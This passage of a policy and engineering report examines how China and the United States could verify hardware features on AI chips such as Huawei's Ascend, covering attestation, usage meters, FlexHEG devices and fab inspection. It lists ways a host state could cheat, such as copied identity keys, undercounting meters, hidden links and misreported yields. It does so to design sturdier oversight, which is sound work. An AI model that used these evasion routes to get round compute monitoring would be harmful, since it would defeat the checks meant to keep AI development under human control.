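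The list covers a limited part of current production. It omits both versions of the Ascend 950, which together account for about 70% of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Private companies such as DeepSeek can also buy chips that are not on the list. If the evaluation centres required an identity certificate for listing, designers would probably build one into all their large chips, because making a separate version for state customers would cost more.

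### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Beijing reacted very differently to identification features that the United States might control. The dispute concerned the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration effectively banned its sale in 2025, then reversed the decision that summer.

On 21 July 2025 China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get in. The ministry said a manufacturer could use one to switch on a microphone or collect data, and it suggested domestic chips for people in the most sensitive posts. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents.

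The CAC's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two grounds for suspicion. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Xinhua's official account, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), also mentions the lawmakers' demands. Neither ground is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and the statement included no technical findings.

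Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, addressed as much to Washington as to Beijing, argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that let the US government recover users' keys and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia did not object to monitoring software that customers knew about and had agreed to.

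Nvidia now requires foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which makes that distinction less reassuring. Customers run the tool openly, but it supports American government audits, and a company that needs Nvidia's chips can't easily refuse. Chinese officials could cite it as the kind of tracking they warned about in 2025, although it is not a hidden backdoor.

The summons was not a penalty, and the fines available under the laws the CAC cited were small for a company of Nvidia's size. A formal cybersecurity review was the larger threat. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure in China then had to remove its products. The Chinese authorities put pressure on Nvidia without a review. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that they had sent companies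 notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work.

Security may not have been China's only motive. American officials had said publicly that selling the H20 would hold back Huawei's growth in China, which gave Beijing an industrial reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. Its later restrictions on the H200 also steered buyers that way. The episode is strong evidence that China will oppose tracking controlled from Washington, but weaker evidence that it would oppose a feature that Chinese engineers had helped to design and could inspect.

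The CSAC standard, published four months later, suggests that the objection is to foreign control rather than to identification itself. It requires an identifier in every compliant chip and forbids any interface that bypasses the chip's protections to reach its internal storage. That ban would rule out the kind of secret access that the CAC alleged, but not a documented certificate that the chip's owner can see.

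### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that could affect how much foreigners learn about Chinese chips. The proposal, announced by the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026), would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and some of these cover chips and computing clusters.

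The fullest description of the thresholds is in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), from a small explanatory site that went through the draft item by item. It lists three restricted items that bear on computing power:

- the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, together with advanced packaging
- the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators
- models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, among other criteria for the most advanced models

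Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the chip item a little differently, as design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips. A 2.5D package places dies side by side on a shared base, which is how most designers connect logic to high-bandwidth memory, while a 3D package stacks them. Huawei's main Ascend chips would fall under either description. A single Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, would be below the cluster threshold, but two joined would exceed it.

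The draft controls knowledge but not finished products. A ministry spokesperson said in published answers that goods made with the listed technologies would be outside the rules, so Huawei could still sell Ascend chips abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres in other countries would get simplified licences.

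Checking a governance feature in an Ascend chip would require the kind of knowledge the draft catalogue protects. An American engineer would want to see the design of the root of trust, and perhaps how it connects to the rest of the chip. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. An inspector reading design files in a Huawei office does not clearly fit any of these cases, but the ministry has reserved the right to add others.

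According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), companies would automatically receive licences, more or less as soon as they file, for technology exports connected with international standards work, joint research that uses foreign resources, or having chips made abroad. Technology that is already public would need no licence. A governance feature developed openly through a standards body would thus meet fewer legal obstacles than a confidential exchange of designs between Huawei and an American agency.

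The model threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in California's law on frontier AI. To apply it, Chinese officials would need to know how much computing went into a model, but companies could report that from their own records. The draft does not call for measurements from the chips.

### Registers of chips and computing centres

Neither the CSAC standard nor the draft catalogue creates a register of chips and their owners. The standard provides an identifier but does not specify who should collect it.

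The catalogue comes with a register of technology exports, which exporters have had to use since the day of the announcement. They must enter their own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. A week after the announcement, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The ministry can evidently impose a reporting duty on AI companies very quickly. A register of large computing centres would need different information, but the government could get much of it from the companies that sell and install the chips.

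Beijing has less reason than Washington to trace its chips for export control. The October draft does not restrict exports of finished Chinese chips, so reselling an Ascend chip from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur would not breach it. Beijing might still want to know where scarce chips go within China, for example to give favoured developers priority, but this is an inference from the shortage, and the rules do not state it as a purpose.

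### A basis for verification or a barrier to it

Chinese policy on these points is fairly well documented. Its attitude to verification by a foreign government is mostly a matter of inference.

| Subject | Documented policy | What Beijing might want from an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying chips | A voluntary standard requires an identifier and recommends a certificate | Identification whose keys and records stay under Chinese control |
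| Foreign tracking | The CAC summoned Nvidia over tracking and alleged backdoors | No feature that only the United States can operate or inspect |
| Chip designs | The draft catalogue restricts exports of design technology | Tests on finished chips, with little access to design files |
| International cooperation | The commerce ministry supports dialogue on the spread of AI and loss of control over it | A part in writing any shared rules |

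On a hopeful reading, an agreement could build on work China has already done. Five of its main chip designers have helped define a root of trust, an identity certificate and a trusted execution environment, and write tests for each. Negotiators could start from the eight recommended items and discuss which to make compulsory. Chinese officials could more easily defend a feature at home if it came from a Chinese standard, and they could promote it through procurement before the two countries had agreed on anything else.

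The rules' stated purposes support a more cautious reading. The standard protects chips and the data on them from attackers, the procurement list favours suppliers that foreign governments cannot cut off, and the catalogue keeps valuable designs in China. None of them provides for checks by another state. One of the two centres behind the procurement list specialises in protecting state secrets and would be unlikely to share its test results with American inspectors.

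The guarded reading better explains why the rules exist, but it does not rule out using them for verification. Nuclear powers also built their security systems for themselves before they negotiated limited access for inspectors. The Chinese rules mainly reduce the engineering work, since a certificate designed to reassure a cloud customer can also identify a chip to an inspector. They do little to settle who would hold the keys or whether a foreign laboratory could test the chips. In September 2026, Beijing and Washington agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to report incidents to each other. They can raise those questions in the dialogue, but the agreement does not commit China to admitting inspectors.

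## Features that both states could specify and trust

China and the United States could probably agree on a feature that reports a chip's identity, its firmware and how much work it has done. The feature would not need a way to switch the chip off, and Ascend and Nvidia chips already contain much of the hardware for it. Agreeing on who controls the keys that sign the reports would be difficult, because neither government can rely on a report signed only by the other country's chipmaker. If the two governments agreed on a design by the end of 2027, the first Ascend chip with new circuits for it would probably be the 990, due in 2030.

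### Why one side's signature proves little to the other

Each government fears that a feature designed by the other would hide a way to spy on its chips or disable them, and that the other's own chips would report falsely. For Nvidia chips in Shanghai, the main worry is hidden American functions. For Huawei's Ascend chips in Guizhou, Washington would worry mostly about false reports, since China controls the designer, the factory and the data center. Beijing would also worry about hidden functions in the Ascends once American engineers had helped specify a feature in them.

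If Huawei alone certified the keys in Ascend chips, it could create a key on an ordinary server and certify that the key belongs to an Ascend in a declared data centre. Huawei could then use the server to sign any report it wanted, while the real chip trained a model somewhere else. An American verifier would find nothing wrong, because the signature and the certificate would both be valid. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the design of remote attestation does not prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from doing this together.

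Nvidia's signature has the same weakness for Beijing. An American agency with access to Nvidia's keys could pass off a fake chip as genuine and wait for a Chinese customer to send it secrets. The agency could not use the fake to read the memory of chips already running. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor rather than removing the need for it.

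The key that signs firmware is more dangerous than the one that certifies identities, because its holder can change what the chip does. An update could leak data, stop the chip or make it undercount its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests revoking the designer's usual authority to approve firmware, and mentions that a verifier could take it over. In a US–China agreement, giving Washington that authority over Huawei's chips would only shift the risk to Huawei's customers, who would then depend on Washington to approve their firmware.

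### What each feature reveals

The five main candidates differ in how much they reveal and in how much harm a cheat could do.

| Feature | What the verifier learns | What the host state exposes | What a cheat could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which declared chips still respond | The size of its fleet, and rough locations if replies are timed | The host answers with a copied key and moves the real chip |
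| Firmware attestation | Which firmware a chip is running | Firmware versions, which may have known weaknesses | The host changes the firmware between checks |
| Usage metering | How much work a chip has done | How busy its data centres are | The host makes the meter undercount |
| Interconnect limits | How many chips can work together | The layout of its clusters | The host adds a hidden link |
| Expiring licences | Which chips are still in use | Its dependence on whoever signs the licences | The signer withholds a licence, or the host removes the check |

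Even identity would cost China something, because Huawei does not publish how many chips it makes.

In firmware attestation, a verifier compares the fingerprint in a chip's report with the fingerprint of approved firmware. This check is pointless if Huawei alone says what the approved fingerprint is. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides produce the approved fingerprint together, by simulating a correct start-up on hardware that hides the host's private code. To catch firmware changes between checks, they suggest a counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware.

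A usage meter can show that a chip was busy, but it may not distinguish one large training run from many small ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a meter that tracks work across chips. Each chip keeps a count of its own operations and a separate count for every chip whose data has reached it. It attaches these counts to any data it sends, and the receiving chip compares them with its own and keeps the higher count for each source.

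For example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in all. If the chips exchanged only running totals, B's total of 3,000 would already include A's 2,000 operations, and A would count them twice when it added B's total to its own. A list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data the chips normally exchange.

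A developer could still save a half-trained model, reload it as if it were new data and restart the count of operations from zero. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to approve outside data, or make the developer wait before using it. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and the wait were three months, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take about two and a half years.

An interconnect limit set by number of chips, such as the groups of 128 that Scher and Thiergart describe, would allow less computing power per group with Chinese chips than with American ones. A group of 128 Ascend 950s has the computing power of only about 65 H100s. Beijing would therefore probably want the limit set in units of computing power.

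The chips could enforce such a limit by encrypting everything they send, so that only approved partners could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. By the same arithmetic, an Ascend 950 would need about 15%, because it has half the H100's computing speed and more than twice its link speed. Dedicated encryption circuits would reduce the computing power needed, and Huawei says it has some.

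### Sharing control of keys and designs

The two governments could keep their own registers of chip keys instead of relying on Huawei's certificates. Each chip would generate its key pair inside its security circuit at the factory, and observers from both countries would record the public key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party overseeing production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. If Huawei later certified a key made on a server, that key would be missing from the American register. To get around the registers, Huawei would have to copy a real chip's private key, and its ability to do that would depend on the circuit the factory actually made.

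The chip could store a public key from each government and accept a firmware update only if both had signed it. Neither government could then secretly change the reporting function, but either could block an urgent security fix. The specification could reduce this risk by separating the reporting function from the rest of the chip. Huawei would keep signing the firmware that manages power and memory, and the two governments would sign only the small program that counts and reports.

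That separation would be most convincing in a security module with its own processor and memory. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for hardware roots of trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares three ways for rival states to arrive at a design they trust.

The quickest approach is to review and adapt an existing design. But commercial designs often protect poorly against a hostile owner, and even a public design can hide a subtle flaw. For example, cryptographers have long suspected that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a federal standard for generating random numbers.

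Designing a module jointly from scratch would take longer but make such a flaw harder to hide, because each side would have to justify every choice to the other. An inspector would still need to check that the module was properly connected. Baker and colleagues warn that an open-source root of trust could be a decoy that the rest of the chip does not use.

States that cannot work together could each supply their own module. Every output would pass through both modules, and the chip would lock if their results differed. Neither state would have to trust the other's module, but either could stop the chip by making its own module give wrong results. If the modules only produced reports, a mismatch would invalidate a report but leave the chip running.

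A module also needs protection from anyone who can open the server. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, though it does not prevent entry. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want to make them hard to open unnoticed. They would not have each bloc build the other's modules, because a deliberate flaw in a module's licence function could restrict the other side's chips.

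Inspectors would not have to examine every enclosure. If a host had secretly opened a fraction *p* of them, a random sample of *k* would include at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one in a thousand of the 160,000 chips at DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia had its enclosure opened, inspecting a random sample of 3,200 chips, or 2%, would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those 160. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses the same sampling formula for checking records of data traffic. Inspectors would also have to recognise the marks of tampering, and laboratories have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals.

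Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that needs no jointly trusted chip. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and sends fingerprints of all the traffic to the verifier. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the other's signals, so each can check the signals but not alter them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

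The gateway checks data leaving the building for the results of hidden work, so it would not replace a report from the chip. A cheater could also hide data in a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case, a cheater using 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

### A worked exchange

Engineers usually describe attestation with three roles, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) takes from an internet standard. The attester, here an Ascend 950 in a declared data centre, makes the report. The verifier, a technical office serving both governments, checks it, and the relying party, the US government, acts on the result. Thirty days ago the chip's counter stood at 4.000 × 10²¹ operations.

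1. The verifier sends the chip *r*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip joins its identity, firmware fingerprint and operation count to the random number: m = ID ‖ F ‖ C ‖ r.
3. The chip signs this message with its private key and returns the message and the signature, σ = Sign(sk, m).
4. The verifier looks up the identity in its register and tests the signature with the public key recorded there.
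5. The verifier confirms that *r* is the number it sent and that F matches firmware both governments have approved.
6. The verifier compares C, which is now 4.778 × 10²¹, with the previous count.

The signature, the firmware fingerprint and the random number are the standard checks described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The counter adds a plausibility check. The chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, or 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days. The count rose by 7.8 × 10²⁰, so the chip averaged about 30% of its peak speed.

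That figure would fit either a training run or a busy chatbot, so the verifier has to compare it with what the data centre declared. If the chip had been declared idle, the operator would have to explain the difference. A lower count than last time would suggest somebody had reset the meter, and an increase above 2.6 × 10²¹ would mean the meter or the chip's stated speed was wrong. The specification would also have to define an operation, because an H100, for example, performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.

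If a chip does not respond to the verifier, it may be broken or somebody may have moved it, and an inspector would have to find out which. Without an internet connection, the operator can carry the messages in and out on a storage device, but the verifier then cannot use the reply time to estimate the chip's location. The verifier cannot detect unregistered chips through this exchange.

### Chinese and Western cryptographic standards

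Chinese and American equipment often use different algorithms for the signature in step 3. A typical Western chip uses ECDSA for signatures and SHA-256 for fingerprints. The Chinese counterparts are SM2 and SM3. Both signature schemes use elliptic curves and produce 64-byte signatures with 256-bit keys. SHA-256 and SM3 both produce 256-bit fingerprints.

The schemes resemble each other but are not interchangeable. ECDSA signs a fingerprint of the message alone, while SM2 first adds Z, a fingerprint of the signer's identity, public key and curve:

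ECDSA: e = SHA-256(m)

SM2: e = SM3(Z ‖ m)

They then combine *e* with the private key differently, so software written for one rejects signatures from the other. This is a small engineering problem. The International Organization for Standardization has adopted both signature schemes, and the Trusted Platform Module specification includes codes for all four algorithms.

A joint specification could give each chip a separate key for each signature scheme and require it to sign every report twice. This would be safer than labelling each report with the algorithm used and letting the verifier accept either, which would allow a forger to succeed by breaking only the weaker one. The report would contain both a SHA-256 and an SM3 fingerprint of the firmware, and the verifier would reject it unless both signatures were valid. Each government could then rely on the algorithm it trusted. The second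 signature and fingerprint would add about 100 bytes to each report.

The random number generator is a more likely place to hide a backdoor. ECDSA and SM2 both use a new secret random number for each signature, and anyone who can predict that number can calculate the private key from a single signature. The chip can avoid this by deriving the number from its private key and the message. It still needs good randomness once, when it creates its keys, so both governments would want to examine the generator closely.

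A large quantum computer could break both signature schemes. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures designed to resist quantum attacks, and a chip that will be in use into the late 2030s should probably have one as a third signature.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design for rival states is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The researcher David Dalrymple first imagined a device that would enforce rules agreed by many countries without needing to report to anyone. It would have no software faults and would resist all tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) judges key parts of that vision infeasible for early versions, and broadens the idea to include devices that verify but do not enforce.

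A FlexHEG device has a guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's work, and a secure enclosure around the processor and the accelerator. In the stronger versions, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", the only path for data and instructions into or out of the accelerator. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or sending a result to another chip. The guarantee processor recalculates a random sample of these operations and compares its answers with the accelerator's. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

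The device uses these checks to build a record of the whole computation and tests that record against the agreed rules. It can then sign a statement that, for example, a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the model or the data. Nobody has yet built the automatic checking this requires. Petrie and Aarne estimate that recording computations accurately would take about 24 person-years of work, and that testing the records against rules would take at least 14 more. They estimate that a complete programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

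FlexHEG suits Huawei's Ascend chips in one respect, because the interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. Huawei could therefore keep most of the chip's design secret, and China's draft export catalogue would be less of an obstacle. Engineers could also add the interlock to existing servers by replacing the network card.

That shortcut works less well for Huawei's large clusters. In an Atlas 950 SuperPoD, data passes between chips over Huawei's own links, bypassing any interlock in the network card. One SuperPoD has the computing power of about 4,100 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 30% utilisation. To monitor such a run, the interlock would have to sit on links about 20 times as fast as the best current network cards, or rely on samples of the chips' memory.

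FlexHEG rules can change after the chips are sold. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approving state must sign a new set of rules. Each set expires after a period such as three months, which forces owners to install the next one. If the states cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them can extend the old ones, so no single state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

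This compromise works poorly with only two approvers. If an extension needs both signatures, either government can lock all the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, either government could sign stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old ones and use them in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which would prevent conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to further research. They also describe a permanent minimum set of rules that would always let small clusters run, though this would be very hard to build into early versions.

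### The objection to any disabling function

Either government could reasonably refuse a function that might let a rival switch off its data centres in a crisis. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let an international council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance.

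Features that only report largely avoid the objection. If a chip reports a violation, or stops reporting, the other government decides how to respond. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for reporting. A device that enforces needs an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it, for instance with a voltage surge, and a fault could trigger this by mistake.

Reporting alone may also make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that must each decide whether to cheat. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, cheating pays when

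U × (1 − D) × W > 1.

U is the value of winning an AI race, D is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and W is the cheat's chance of winning. With U at 1.5 and D at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if W is above 74%. This threshold depends heavily on U and falls to 56% when U is 2.

The type of agreement affects W. Under a reporting agreement, a state that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips without restriction, so the cheater gains only a short lead. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the controls can pull ahead while its rival's chips remain locked. However, reporting does not physically prevent violations, and both sides could start dangerous training runs as soon as the agreement broke down.

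Careless design can still turn a reporting feature into a disabling one. If secure boot accepts only firmware that both governments have signed, and that firmware expires, either government can stop the chips by refusing to sign a replacement. Measured boot avoids this because the chip runs whatever firmware its owner loads and reports the firmware's fingerprint. The verifier can then detect any unapproved firmware, provided that a separate circuit, which the owner cannot change, makes the report.

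Licences can also be made less threatening. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the host state's own chips approve the licences and the other side only monitors the requests. China would license its own Ascend chips, and the United States would learn which were in use but could not refuse a licence. The licensing chips could still be sabotaged, so China would want to keep spares in secure places.

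### How soon an Ascend could carry the feature

The timing depends on whether the feature needs new circuits. The estimates below assume the two governments agree on a specification by the end of 2027, which would be fast for a negotiation that has not begun.

| Route | Time needed after agreement | First Ascend generation |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware for existing security circuits | Perhaps a year | 960 or 970, if their circuits are suitable |
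| Separate module or network card | About two to four years | Any generation whose servers can take it |
| New circuits in the chip | One to four years | 980 at the earliest, more probably 990 |

The firmware estimate is the least certain, because Huawei has not said which security functions its newest chips have. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of FlexHEG, a separate module, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne allow two to four years for deployment if the module fits easily into current data centres.

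Petrie and Aarne estimate that new circuits would take one to four years to reach all leading chip designs, and they note reports that major changes at Nvidia take three years. The Ascend 970 is due in late 2028, and SMIC needs eight months for production, so the chip's design would have to be final by early 2028, within weeks of the agreement. The 980, due in 2029, would leave about a year for design and testing, which might be enough for a small module that engineers had already developed. The 990 would leave about two years, and Huawei will be redesigning that chip anyway to stack its logic dies.

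Older chips would remain useful for years afterwards. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that a new generation takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips from frontier development. Counting from 2030, that would happen in about 2033 or 2034. The estimate is based on Nvidia's rapidly growing output, but scarcity would probably keep older Ascends in use longer.

Politics could delay the feature more than engineering does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is the main obstacle to hardware governance, and that chipmakers would prefer one international standard to several national ones. This is plausible for identity and simple reporting, which use familiar technology, but it understates the difficulty of securing the feature against a state that owns the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the gap between commercial attestation and attestation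 fit for that task is "substantial but is narrowing".

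## Checking at the fab that chips carry the agreed features

Inspectors with access to China's chip factories could probably tell if tens of thousands of Ascends went missing from production. They would find it harder to show that every chip contains the agreed security circuit and nothing that bypasses it. Researchers can find small alterations in chips with fairly coarse circuits, but they have not yet shown that they can do so across a whole chip with circuits as fine as SMIC's.

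Both checks matter because a chip's signed reports depend on what the factory actually made. A factory could leave out part of the circuit, keep copies of the keys, or make extra chips that never enter the register.

### From design file to shipment

The steps below assume the feature is part of the Ascend's logic die. Aarne and Petrie would put security cameras and a resident representative of each major bloc at every site.

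1. Huawei completes the design files, which give the shape of every layer on the die. Inspectors compare the feature with the joint specification and record a fingerprint of the whole file. Huawei could still send SMIC a different file.
2. A mask shop turns the file into masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer. Inspectors compare the masks with the approved file and seal them between production runs. They might not know about a second set of masks that leaves out the feature.
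3. SMIC feeds blank wafers into the production line. Inspectors count them and compare the total with SMIC's purchases. Because SMIC prints phone chips on the same machines, it could record Ascend wafers as phone wafers.
4. A tester touches probes to each finished die and separates the working dies from the faulty ones. Inspectors record the results, but someone could program the tester to reject good dies and collect them later as scrap.
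5. Memory makers deliver HBM stacks to the packaging plant, where inspectors check them against the makers' records. Smuggled stacks, and those in old stockpiles, do not appear in these records.
6. The plant joins the logic dies and memory into packages. Inspectors count the successes and failures. The plant could report a working package as a failure, or use a die from a wafer that nobody inspected.
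7. The chip creates its identity key, and inspectors record the public half. A hidden server could answer in the chip's place.
8. An organisation other than the manufacturer tests the finished chip, including its reports of identity and use. This test would probably miss a hidden function that waits for a secret trigger.
9. The chips leave in tamper-evident packaging through a monitored exit. Inspectors count them, but an accelerator is small enough to carry out in a bag.

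Some of these weaknesses have simple remedies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 dies the size of the Ascend 910C's, or about 460 phone chips of 137 square millimetres. Inspectors could therefore distinguish an Ascend wafer from a phone wafer using a camera too blurred to show any circuit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests catching unrecorded production by putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supplies, and by checking the building's layout for secret rooms.

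Aarne and Petrie also propose locking the machines so that they can print only the approved design until an international representative authorises another. They intend this mainly for factories making separate security processors. It would suit SMIC's Ascend lines less well, because SMIC would need permission each time it switched to another customer's chip. Aarne and Petrie's idea of distributing finished chips to customers at random is easier to adopt, and would stop someone who had altered a batch from arranging to buy it.

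Inspectors also have to put their checkpoints in the right places. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an overhead track carrying wafers between them. The fabs work as one factory, but only one is on the US Entity List. Inspectors who watched only the doors of the listed building would miss any wafers that left by the track.

Chip companies already have some experience tracking their products this closely. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that employees have watched over a production run and followed the chips to their destination.

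### Writing the identity key

The chip should generate its own key, because someone at the factory could copy a root key burned in from outside, as in GuardAIn. It should do so after packaging, when swapping the die would be difficult. The procedure could work like this:

1. An inspector's recorder sends the chip a random number and tells it to create a key pair.
2. The chip keeps the private key, signs the random number with it, and returns the signature and the public key.
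3. Recorders belonging to both governments save the public key and check that no other chip has the same one.
4. The test station blows a fuse that closes the factory's test port and prevents the chip from creating a second identity.
5. The recorder sends another random number to confirm that the chip still answers with the same key.

The riskiest period is before the fourth step. Engineers need the test port to find manufacturing faults, but an open port might also let them read the private key. The check for duplicates would show if the random number generator were very poor, but not if it had a backdoor.

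Scher and Thiergart mention a physical unclonable function as an alternative to storing a permanent key in fuses. It derives a chip's identity from tiny random differences between chips. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the circuit did not leak the chip's key.

Huawei could still register a server's key by connecting the server, instead of a chip, to the test station. Inspectors could catch this by taking random chips from the end of the line and testing them on their own equipment. A chip without the registered private key would fail. An identity with no chip would also show up as a surplus when inspectors compared the number of registered identities with the number of chips shipped.

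### Counting chips as a material balance

Inspectors can estimate how many chips a factory should have produced from the materials it used:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package × assembly rate

The number of packages that survive assembly should match the number of identities issued. It should also match the number of HBM stacks used, divided by the number of stacks in each package and multiplied by the assembly rate, which is the share of packages that survive.

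Suppose SMIC makes 50,000 wafers of an Ascend 910C-type chip in a year. Each wafer holds 80 dies, and each package needs two dies and eight HBM stacks. This scale is realistic, since AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) judges that China's lithography machines can print millions of high-end logic dies this year. If 25% of the dies work and 80% of the packages survive, Huawei gets 400,000 chips. But suppose SMIC tells inspectors that only 22% of the dies work.

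| Quantity | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Dies printed | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Yield | 22% | 25% |
| Working dies | 880,000 | 1,000,000 |
| HBM stacks consumed | 3,520,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Packages assembled | 440,000 | 500,000 |
| Finished chips | 352,000 | 400,000 |

The difference is 48,000 chips, or about 38,400 H100e. That is almost exactly enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 30% utilisation. For each percentage point of yield that inspectors cannot verify, the fab could hide 16,000 chips.

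Inspectors cannot verify a claimed yield by looking up the normal one, because yields change as engineers improve the process and differ between chip designs. Epoch AI's example implied a yield of about 18% for dies of this size, so a claim of 22% would not look suspicious.

Counting memory makes this fraud harder, because Huawei would also have to keep the hidden chips' 480,000 HBM stacks out of the records. It could do so by using smuggled stacks, or if CXMT understated its own yield. The check is weaker for the Ascend 950PR, whose memory is probably harder to distinguish from CXMT's ordinary products.

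A better defence is to keep and count the rejected dies. In the example, SMIC would report 3.12 million rejects, of which 120,000, or 3.8%, would work. If inspectors retested 77 rejects chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one working die. Some dies rejected in good faith would also pass a second test, so inspectors would need to retest a few hundred to tell a normal error rate from a suspicious one. If SMIC had already removed the working dies, inspectors would count 120,000 fewer rejects than it reported.

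This requires both sides to agree on what counts as a reject. Chip designers often sell a die with a few faulty cores by switching those cores off, so a die that fails the test for a full-speed Ascend might still work in a slower one. The safest rule would be to destroy every reject in front of inspectors once they have finished testing it.

Inspectors would also have to count unfinished wafers at the start and end of each period. Otherwise SMIC could blame production delays for missing chips. Production at SMIC takes eight months, so at a steady rate of 50,000 wafers a year, about 33,000 would be in progress at any moment.

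Nuclear inspectors have long used similar accounts for uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia made plans to do so but never carried them out. This record is encouraging, but three-quarters of a chip fab's product may legitimately be scrap, a complication nuclear inspectors do not face.

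### How many chips to test

A correct count does not show that the chips are sound. For that, inspectors have to take some of them apart or test them thoroughly. Rearranging the sampling formula for opened enclosures gives the number they must test to have confidence *c* of finding at least one bad chip when a share *p* is bad:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip that lacks the agreed features, inspectors would need to test a random sample of 299 chips if 1% lack them, or 2,995 if 0.1% do. The number depends very little on how many chips the factory makes, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

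The sample size inspectors need depends on how many altered chips would be dangerous. The table assumes an annual output of 400,000 chips, each equal to 0.8 H100e.

| What the altered chips could do in 100 days | Altered chips | Share of output | Sample for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform 10²⁶ operations | 48,750 | 12.2% | 24 |
| Perform 10²⁵ operations | 4,875 | 1.2% | 245 |

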